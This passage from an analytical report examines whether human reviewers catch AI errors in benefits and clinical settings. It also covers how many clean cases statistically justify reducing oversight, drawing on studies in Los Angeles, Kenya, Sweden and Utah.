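The caseworkers also made the opposite mistake. When 96–100% of the chatbot's suggestions were correct, they still got only 76% of the questions right, because they rejected so many correct suggestions. In the model's terms, *r* was large. An agency that saw only the final answers would have thought the chatbot much worse than it was.

These caseworkers had a harder task than most reviewers would, because the researchers asked them not to use Google or other tools. The experiment is therefore better evidence that caseworkers can't judge a suggestion from memory than that they would miss the same errors with a policy manual open. More than a third of the caseworkers also failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too, which seems reasonable.

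*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) tested 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to receive a small loan or a paid task. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

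The professionals followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women, while those with the biased AI discriminated against women and Italians. Yet even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Their scepticism gave little protection because they applied it to good and bad advice alike. Telling Joan's caseworker to be more suspicious of the system could give equally little protection.

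### How this fits with studies of human and AI teams

Most published studies of human and AI teams are much more positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most reported benefits, particularly when clinicians interpreted images and other diagnostic tests. But a team can do better on average even when its human member catches few of the AI's errors. Across all the chatbots, the Los Angeles caseworkers scored 21 percentage points higher with suggestions than without, but wrong suggestions still halved their accuracy.

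An average benefit supports giving people the tool, but it is a poor reason to rely on them to stop its mistakes. The review contains little further evidence on whether they can be relied on for that. According to Strong and colleagues, most of the studies measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes, and although many discussed patient safety, few tested it.

Some evidence suggests that professionals rely on AI less in real work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some physicians received help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying its assessments, and found that the notes of those with and without PreA were practically indistinguishable. This is reassuring about copying, but it does not give a value for *d*, because nobody planted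 errors to see whether the physicians would catch them.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers may also get worse at reviewing as they come to depend on the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors there then did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without.

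The study looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Zhou is rightly cautious about calling this a loss of skill. The study was observational, the patients before and after differed in sex and in how many had sedation, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose skill. They may have searched less carefully once they were used to having help, which would be easier to reverse.

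Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found contrary evidence in a longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). They followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients and found no decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas even seemed to improve. But this study was also observational, and in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) the researchers say that studies of skill loss differ too much to support definite conclusions.

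If caseworkers lose skill, *d* falls during the stage in which Joan's agency relies on them, and if the agency later has to withdraw the system, they will be worse at the work they take over than they were when the agency measured them as the comparator. Giving caseworkers a regular share of claims to decide without the system would help keep them in practice and would show whether they were getting worse.

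### Can required review do harm?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks governments have put far too much faith in human review. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies assume people can do the job, though hardly anyone has tested that assumption and the evidence suggests they can't.

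His more original claim is that such policies can make matters worse. An agency might hesitate to adopt an algorithm that makes serious mistakes, but requiring a person to approve each output makes adoption look safe, even if that person catches few of the mistakes. The agency then adopts the algorithm without fixing its faults. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green's examples include the Loomis case, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and trusted judges to use their discretion.

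A staged rollout also risks removing the reviewer without anyone having to show that the system is good enough by itself. An organization can first justify using the system because a reviewer is present, and then justify removing the reviewer because of the clean record that the reviewer helped to produce.

The usual reply is that review fails when institutions set it up badly. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that, besides being present, clinicians need the knowledge to judge an output, room to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, makes a similar case. Its list of wrong assumptions includes the ideas that operators have the authority to decide and that they have suitable ways to override the system. On this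 view, Joan's caseworker needs time to open the payslip, information that doesn't come from the system, and the power to pay her without a fight.

Time is scarce in many agencies. *Green* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". But bad advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had more than 12 minutes per case and could consult their usual sources. More time probably helps only if people use it to look for evidence against the proposal.

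Authority to overrule the AI hasn't been enough either. The bankers and recruiters in the European experiment could use it whenever they liked, but the biased AI still changed whom they chose. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A caseworker with a monthly target may approve Joan's refusal for much the same reason. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that requiring human review without changing pay and accountability can create an illusion of control.

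The case for giving caseworkers independent information is stronger, partly because these experiments barely tested it. The European professionals had only the facts that the biased AI had used, and the Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memories, so their failures don't show that a caseworker with Joan's payslip would fail too. Even a very careful caseworker who sees only the system's summary of Joan's income can't discover that the system misread her payslip. An agency could go further and have caseworkers record their own decision before they see the system's proposal, which would protect Joan well but save hardly any work.

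Reviewers also need feedback, however much time and authority they have. Participants in the European study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. When errors are hard to observe, reviewers won't learn this from ordinary work. Planted errors can provide that feedback, and the DiagnosUs experiment suggests that people miss less with the right mix of known cases.

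The reply is therefore plausible, but an agency can't assume its own review meets these conditions. It has to measure *d* with its own caseworkers, at their normal workload. Green's alternative would require something like this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process. Planted errors could provide the evidence about oversight, but even a very high *d* would not settle whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

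## How many cases does a step up in autonomy need?

Suppose an independent expert checks 100 of the system's decisions at Joan's agency and finds no serious errors. The agency now wants to send out refusals without a caseworker's approval. But a system that makes a serious error in 2% of its decisions has a 13% chance of making none in 100. The agency therefore has to work out how high the system's error rate could plausibly be, given this record.

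If each decision fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate when no failures are observed, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This bound is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small.

| Clean cases | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures a month at that rate, in 10,000 decisions |
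|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the failure rate were above the bound. It does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the agency knew about the system beforehand.

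The number of cases needed depends on how much harm a failure does. A run of 250 cases without a failure, the length of the first stage in Utah's prescription pilot, only rules out failure rates above 1.2%. To show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, Joan's agency would need about 30,000 decisions without a failure, or three months of claims, and an expert would have to read them all. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases if none fail, but about 4,700 if one does.

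The same problem arises on a larger scale with self-driving cars. US drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) says that a new type of car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher.

### A hundred conversations in Boston

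*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, with 100 patients of a large primary care clinic in Boston. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, AMIE asked each patient about their symptoms by text and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every conversation live and had to stop it if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked. No physician stopped a conversation.

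That record is still consistent with 2.95% of conversations needing to be stopped. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, so if AMIE had talked to all those patients, up to 43 conversations might have needed stopping. The researchers chose 100 because the clinic could manage that many and because their earlier tests with actors were similar in size. They did not derive the number from a limit on acceptable risk.

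The result also depends on what counts as a failure. On three occasions, the supervising physician made a remark to the patient during the chat or at the end. One remark corrected AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. Another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third clarified symptoms to rule out an emergency. If all three counted as failures, the upper limit would rise from 2.95% to about 7.6%.

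The study's patients differed from those a clinic usually sees. It excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints, anyone clinic staff had already judged to need emergency care, people whose main language was not English, and people who had only a phone to chat on. Of the 140 patients who agreed to take part, 114 started a conversation with AMIE and 100 completed it. Participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. Two people were not screened out beforehand because their charts gave a different reason for the visit, but during the chat they turned out to have concerns related to pregnancy or mental health. The researchers left them out of the 100, but a clinic using AMIE without supervision would meet such patients.

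The most serious gap is in emergencies, because a chatbot that talks to patients before a doctor does must recognize those who need to go to hospital at once. None of the 100 patients went to emergency care from the study, so Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE's ability to handle this "remains unstudied". For that task *n* is 0, and the zero-failure bound is 100%. The study is good evidence that a clinic can run such a trial under close supervision, and it supports the larger supervised trials that the researchers call for, but it is very weak evidence for removing the supervisor.

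### Detecting a small rise in harm

A zero-failure bound suits harms that should almost never happen. Other harms happen under any process, so the agency needs to know whether the system makes them more frequent. For example, the randomized trial of AI advice in Kenya found no significant difference in treatment failures. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

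Suppose the advice really did raise failures from 2.0% to 2.2%. The number of people each group needs for a trial to detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (its power). To detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, the trial needs about 80,000 people per group.

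*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of 9,691 patients in two groups. If the groups were about equal in size, the trial had only about an 11% chance of detecting this rise and could reliably detect only a much larger one, to about 2.9%. The trial was large by the standards of medical AI, but its result is compatible with two extra treatment failures per 1,000 patients and also with fewer failures than before.

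The required number falls quickly for larger differences, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% takes only about 1,100 people per group. Before an agency decides how many cases to collect, it should therefore decide what rise in harm it would not accept. If it collects the cases first, it will be tempted to treat "no significant difference" as "no difference".

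Shadow mode allows a comparison with fewer claims, because the system and the caseworkers decide the same ones. Suppose the system alone is wrong on 0.4% of claims, the caseworkers alone on 0.2%, and both on another 1.8%. Their error rates are again 2.2% and 2.0%, but about 12,000 claims would be enough to detect the difference. If each claim is either paid or refused, an expert would have to read only the 70 or so on which they disagree. However, this comparison measures wrong decisions rather than what happens to people afterwards.

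### When a clean case counts for less

These calculations assume that cases are independent. Suppose 200 of the agency's 1,000 clean claims came from workers at one firm with identical payslips. A system that reads one of these payslips correctly will probably read them all correctly, so the 200 claims may provide little more evidence than one claim.

Patients who share a clinician can also have similar outcomes. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*c* − 1)*ρ*, where *c* is the number of cases in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. In the Kenyan trial, 103 clinical officers saw about 94 patients each, so even a correlation of 0.01 would nearly double the 80,000.

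Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that wrongly assuming tests are independent sometimes makes a system look safer than it is. In some of their scenarios, a record without failures gives less confidence than a record with a few, because the record without failures may come from a long run of easy cases, while isolated failures at least show that one failure doesn't lead to a string of others.

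The cases must also resemble those the system will decide later. If 2% of claims involve a lump sum like Joan's, a random 1,000 will include about 20 of them. Even if the system decides all 20 correctly, its failure rate for people in her position could be as high as 14%, although the bound for all claims is 0.3%. The agency can fix this by checking more claims with lump sums and calculating a separate bound for them.

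Unrecorded failures also weaken the count. If people notice only one serious error in ten, 1,000 apparently clean cases leave a rate as high as about 3% possible, instead of 0.3%. This is one reason an absence of complaints is such weak evidence of safety. Vague records can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can either miss a danger or brake for no reason. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Joan's agency should therefore log wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

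Giving the system several chances to pass also weakens the test. Suppose its true failure rate is 1% and the agency requires 300 clean cases. The system has about a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt. But if the agency starts a new batch after each failed batch, the system's chance of passing within ten batches is about 40%. The agency can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% chance among them. With five attempts at 1% each, every batch would need about 460 clean cases.

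Trying several cut-offs on the same cases and keeping the best one creates the same problem. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way to choose which AI answers to release without review. Experts grade a fixed number of pilot answers, and the method tests all the candidate rules together, which limits the chance of choosing one that releases too many wrong answers. It then picks the passing rule that appears to release the most answers. Testing more rules requires more cases. With the simplest correction, an agency that tries 20 cut-offs needs twice as many clean cases for each cut-off as an agency that tries one.

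### Combining a clean record with earlier evidence

Few teams can collect 30,000 clean cases before a step, but most already know something about the failure rate. Joan's agency, for example, has its results from shadow mode. Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with the record. The agency assigns a probability to every possible failure rate (a prior) and updates these probabilities as clean cases come in. But hardly anyone can justify a whole prior, and the answer depends heavily on it when the data contain no failures.

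Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version that Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed, the agency supplies a single number, *t*, which is the probability that the system cannot fail in the way that matters. The remaining probability, 1 − *t*, goes to a single failure rate, *q*. After *r* clean cases, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is then

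[*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)^(*r* + *m*)] / [*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)^*r*]

The denominator is the chance of the *r* clean cases so far, and the numerator is the chance of *r* + *m* clean cases. The agency uses whichever *q* makes the result smallest. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the remaining probability over several failure rates cannot give a lower result, so this is the worst case.

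The worst *q* lies between the extremes, because a system that fails often would almost certainly have failed already, and one that hardly ever fails will probably get through the next *m* cases too. If *t* = 0.5 and *m* = *r*, the formula becomes (1 + *y*²)/(1 + *y*), where *y* is (1 − *q*)^*r*. Its minimum is about 83%, reached when *y* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. After 1,000 clean cases, the worst *q* is about 0.9 failures per 1,000. At that rate, a system could plausibly get through the first 1,000 cases without failing and then fail in the next 1,000.

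A prior that looks cautious can give a far more optimistic answer. Suppose the agency keeps *t* = 0.5 but spreads the other half of the probability evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1. This seems pessimistic because a faulty system would then fail half the time on average. But such a system would be very unlikely to handle 1,000 cases without failing, so the clean record makes the agency almost certain there is no fault. The chance of another 1,000 clean cases is then 99.95% instead of 83%. Strigini and Povyakalo call this kind of caution "deceptive".

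The worst-case answer depends strongly on *t*, as the table shows for an agency with 1,000 clean cases.

| Prior probability *t* that the system cannot fail | Chance that the next 1,000 cases are clean | Further cases with a 95% chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | about 3,100 |
| 0.5 | 83% | about 200 |
| 0.1 | 48% | about 50 |
| 0.01 | 18% | about 20 |
| 0 | no assurance | none |

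A single failure also invalidates the method's argument, because the probability that the system cannot fail drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is appropriate, since people normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails and look for the cause.

The worst *q* also depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. The agency therefore can't use the *q* from this calculation to predict, say, its total number of errors next year.

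### Can anyone defend a value of t for a learned model?

For simple software, *t* can be based on evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest looking at how earlier products of the same process turned out, or at what share of faults the developers' checks usually catch. Neither kind of evidence applies easily to a model that learned its behaviour from data. Bishop and colleagues say that a zero failure probability is not generally plausible for the control functions of self-driving cars, which are complex and rely heavily on machine learning. It seems even less plausible for Joan's system, which has already made serious errors by refusing valid claims in shadow mode.

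One solution is to apply the claim to something simpler than the model. Bishop and colleagues note that nearly all makers of self-driving cars add a separate safety monitor, such as a device that brakes when the car approaches an obstacle too fast. Joan's agency could add a fixed rule that no refusal goes out automatically if any payment is more than twice the claimant's usual monthly pay. If the rule took its figures directly from payroll data, it would catch Joan's case however the model interpreted her payslip. People could inspect such a rule completely, and *t* would be the probability that it stops every seriously wrong refusal. But that probability is low if refusals can go wrong in ways nobody has thought of. Bishop and colleagues consider a high *t* plausible for vehicles in mines and factories but not for cars in ordinary traffic, which benefit claims seem to resemble more closely.

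Another option is to replace "cannot fail" with "fails less than once in 100,000 decisions". This works over a period short enough that such a system would be unlikely to fail at all. But at 10,000 claims a month, a system that failed once in 100,000 decisions would have a 70% chance of at least one serious failure within a year. Showing such a low rate directly would take about 300,000 clean cases, so confidence in it would have to come mainly from judgment.

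Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong judgments made before operation can be. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) shows how much a little doubt matters. If an assessor is 90% sure that the risk is 1 in 10 million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100, the average risk is about 1 in 1,000, almost entirely because of that 10% chance.

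Strong prior confidence, if someone could justify it, would reduce the evidence needed. Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper reports that the 275 million miles would fall to 69 million for an assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than required. But for a learned model that acts without a simple safeguard, it is hard to see what would justify any substantial prior confidence *t*. In that case, the formula is most useful for checking other people's optimism, because it shows how much of a safety claim comes from the record and how much from prior belief.

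### When the model changes

A clean record is direct evidence only about the version that produced it. After 50 conversations in the Boston study, the team switched AMIE's base model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected very little loss of performance, and they may have been right. But each version has only about 50 clean conversations, so a rate of 5.8% is still possible for either one.

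Fixing a fault also creates a new version. Bishop and colleagues warn that a repair to machine learning or very complex conventional software may not lower the failure rate and could even raise it. A history of improvement doesn't solve this problem. Developers of self-driving cars count how often a human driver has to take over, but Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in that number.

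Still, discarding the whole record after each change would be wasteful if the new version is probably no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work out how much an old record might still count. In their example, a self-driving car has a clean record from winter and moves to summer driving. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails less than once in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The goal is to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer. Here, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 clean summer ones. The benefit also levels off. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises the worst-case confidence only from 84% to 90%.

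In this example the car's software stays the same when the season changes, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. An updated model can fail on cases that the old one handled correctly, so an exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 may be too generous for it. As a cheaper first check, Joan's agency can run the new version on claims that an expert has already adjudicated. That would quickly reveal many new errors, but the agency would still need fresh cases, because the developers may have used the old ones to tune the update.

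### Letting use grow with the record

Aircraft regulators face a similar shortage of evidence. They require that no catastrophic failure be expected over the life of an aircraft type, which may mean 100 million flights or more, but there might be only about 1,000 test flights. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that a regulator at first needs only enough evidence for perhaps the first six months, when the fleet is small. If those months pass without failure, they provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

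Bishop and colleagues turn this idea into a rule for self-driving cars. For a given *t* and confidence level, a clean record justifies further use equal to a fixed multiple of past use. At 95% confidence, the multiple is 5 if *t* is about 0.92, 1 if *t* is about 0.82, and only 0.2 if *t* is 0.5. With a multiple of 0.2, 1,000 clean cases would justify 200 more, and 1,200 clean cases would justify another 240.

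Rapid expansion uses up this allowance quickly. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, which supports five times as much further use, or ten more years at the same fleet size. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that makes it last about 15 months. The allowance then grows as the larger fleet builds its own record.

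A series of steps can be much riskier than any single step. Suppose an agency with 1,000 clean cases and *t* = 0.5 doubles its total five times, to 32,000. Each doubling has at least an 83% chance of passing without a failure. For all five together, the guaranteed minimum falls to 54%, barely above the 50% chance the agency initially gave that the system couldn't fail. Growing in steps makes the first failure more likely to come while few people are exposed, so the agency can stop before many more are harmed, but it doesn't make a bad system safe.

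The rule also fits some harms better than others. It is designed for accidents so serious that even one is too many. Bishop and colleagues note that sometimes the main concern is how many accidents there will be. A benefits agency will always make some wrong refusals, so for ordinary errors it should set a maximum rate and test the system against that rate. The rule makes more sense for rare disasters, such as wrongly cutting off someone who depends on the money for medical care.

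Even then, the agency has to know about every failure, and a wrong refusal, unlike a car crash, can look exactly like a correct decision. If an expert adjudicates 500 of the agency's 10,000 decisions in a month and finds no serious error, only those 500 count toward the clean record. With *t* = 0.5 and 95% confidence, that record supports about 100 further decisions, which is less than two hours' work at the agency's normal rate. To expand faster, the agency has to adjudicate more decisions, because waiting longer without checking them adds nothing to the record.

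## How has autonomy been raised in clinical care?

Most medical AI only gives advice, and a clinician decides what to do with it. In Sweden, researchers have tested using AI to replace part of the human checking, and in Utah several companies are working towards systems that prescribe without waiting for a doctor. The evidence for such steps is strongest where someone later finds out what happened to the patients.

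### Advice in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for less time than doctors. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to a language model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red warning before they continue, but they can ignore its advice.

Penda extended the tool in steps but never let it make decisions. The first version, in February 2024, commented only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, so the January 2025 version checks every visit in the background. In a later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red warnings and rated 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate. At that rate, an audit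 of 99 cases would find no unsafe advice about a third of the time.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version of the tool. Independent physicians who rated visits from the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

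The randomized trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. The researchers gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officer did not.

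These raw figures are slightly worse with the tool, but the groups with and without it had different proportions of patients from each clinic. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 310 and 723. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, this imbalance distorts the comparison. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers found 23% lower odds of failure with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

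A tool can prevent many errors but few treatment failures if most errors do no visible harm within two weeks. The reductions that Korom and colleagues report imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half. Yet treatment failed for only 2% of the trial's control group. Even if every failure came from a treatment error, preventing 13% of those errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need about 43,000 patients per group to detect that difference, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

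A less favourable explanation is that the tool improves notes more than care. It prompts clinicians to write down more, and a reviewer who sees only the notes may mistake a fuller record for better treatment. Reviewers in the randomized trial also preferred the notes of officers who had the tool, although patients did not clearly do better. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, grade the visits, its grades showed larger reductions in errors than the physicians' did. GPT-4.1 may rate notes more highly when they follow a similar model's advice.

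Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this explanation at two Nigerian clinics in their 2026 study *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Health workers wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics saw the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the plans with AI help, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and the laboratory results were mixed. Reviewers' approval of records is therefore weak evidence for raising autonomy, since a record leaves out whatever nobody asked about or examined.

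Neither Kenyan study provides much evidence about rare harm. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The researchers call the tool safe, but they warn that the trial could not detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference does not establish equal safety. Their warning deserves more weight than their claim of safety, because detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

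Clinicians also ignored much of the tool's good advice. The trial's experts rated about 92% of the outputs behind red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of them in full. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Patients might benefit if clinicians followed the warnings more often. These results don't show that the tool could treat patients alone, because a clinical officer examined each patient and wrote the notes that the tool read.

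### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A randomized trial of about 106,000 women tested having only one radiologist read most scans. An AI system scored each scan for risk, and only the highest-risk scans went to two radiologists. Interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer.

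Removing a reader could easily hide mistakes, because a woman whose cancer is missed gets a letter saying all is well. But many missed cancers grow enough for the woman or her doctor to notice them before the next screening. Researchers can count these interval cancers, but they have to wait for them to appear.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for screening with two radiologists, and did not produce more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

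The interval cancers matter more than the detection rate. Some cancers that screening finds would never have made the woman ill, so a system can raise its detection rate by finding more of those, without helping anyone or reducing interval cancers. The interval cancer count is still an imperfect measure of misses, because it includes some cancers that grew too fast for any reader to have seen them at the screening and leaves out some slow-growing ones that stay hidden until the next screening. Randomization largely deals with both problems, since they affect both groups. The trial therefore supports removing the extra reader from low-risk scans, but not removing the remaining one.

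### How many renewals must a doctor approve in Utah?

Prescription renewals have no later check equivalent to the next screening. Doctronic's system, which launched in Utah in January 2026, interviews patients online and checks a national pharmacy database. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

Published accounts disagree about how long physicians must approve every renewal. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the threshold as the first 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives it as 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The first account matches the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025, which set a total of 250 patients across all medications. The second matches the revised terms, which require each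 group of medications to reach 250 separately.

The revision matters because the original list contained about 190 drugs in at least nine classes, from birth control to blood thinners. Under the original terms, prior approval could have ended for blood thinners after physicians had checked only a handful of those renewals. If the revised groups follow the list's classes, physicians must approve at least 2,250 renewals before prior approval ends for every drug.

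Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes review of a 10% sample in the second phase. That would be a much weaker check than the agreement's requirement to review every decision after the fact.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no pass marks. The measures include how often the system approves requests, how often physicians agree with it, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician. Later phases add patient satisfaction and speed. None of these measures is a health outcome. Doctronic's proposal does include a yearly review of clinical outcomes, but the pilot lasts only 12 months unless the state extends it.

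In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state promised to track safety, cost, and whether patients take their medicines. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measures for later phases. If the state follows that schedule, it will decide whether to reduce the checking before it knows whether the system helps patients.

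### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not approve a renewal, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

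This second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because nobody gave a second opinion on renewals that the first physician had approved. Out of 1,000 recommended renewals, the first physician would approve 910 and question 90, and the second would approve 60 of those 90. But a second physician would also have questioned some of the other 910. If both physicians are equally strict, that number should be about 60, because it shouldn't matter who reads a case first.

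| Out of 1,000 recommended renewals | Second physician approves | Second physician questions |
|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | about 850 (estimated) | about 60 (estimated) |
| First physician questions | 60 | 30 |

On this estimate, two physicians would both accept only about 85% of the recommendations. The 97% counts every renewal that either physician would accept, so the original 91% is the fairest single figure. The 85% is rough because a request for more information doesn't always mean that a renewal is wrong, and because the second physician may have known about the first one's doubts.

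The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the second reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient about dizziness, both physicians could wrongly approve the renewal. The physicians are in much the same position as a caseworker who sees only the system's summary of Joan's income.

Doctronic rated the medical risk of cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, and the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. These ratings are mildly reassuring about errors the physicians noticed, but they do not cover errors that the physicians and the system both made.

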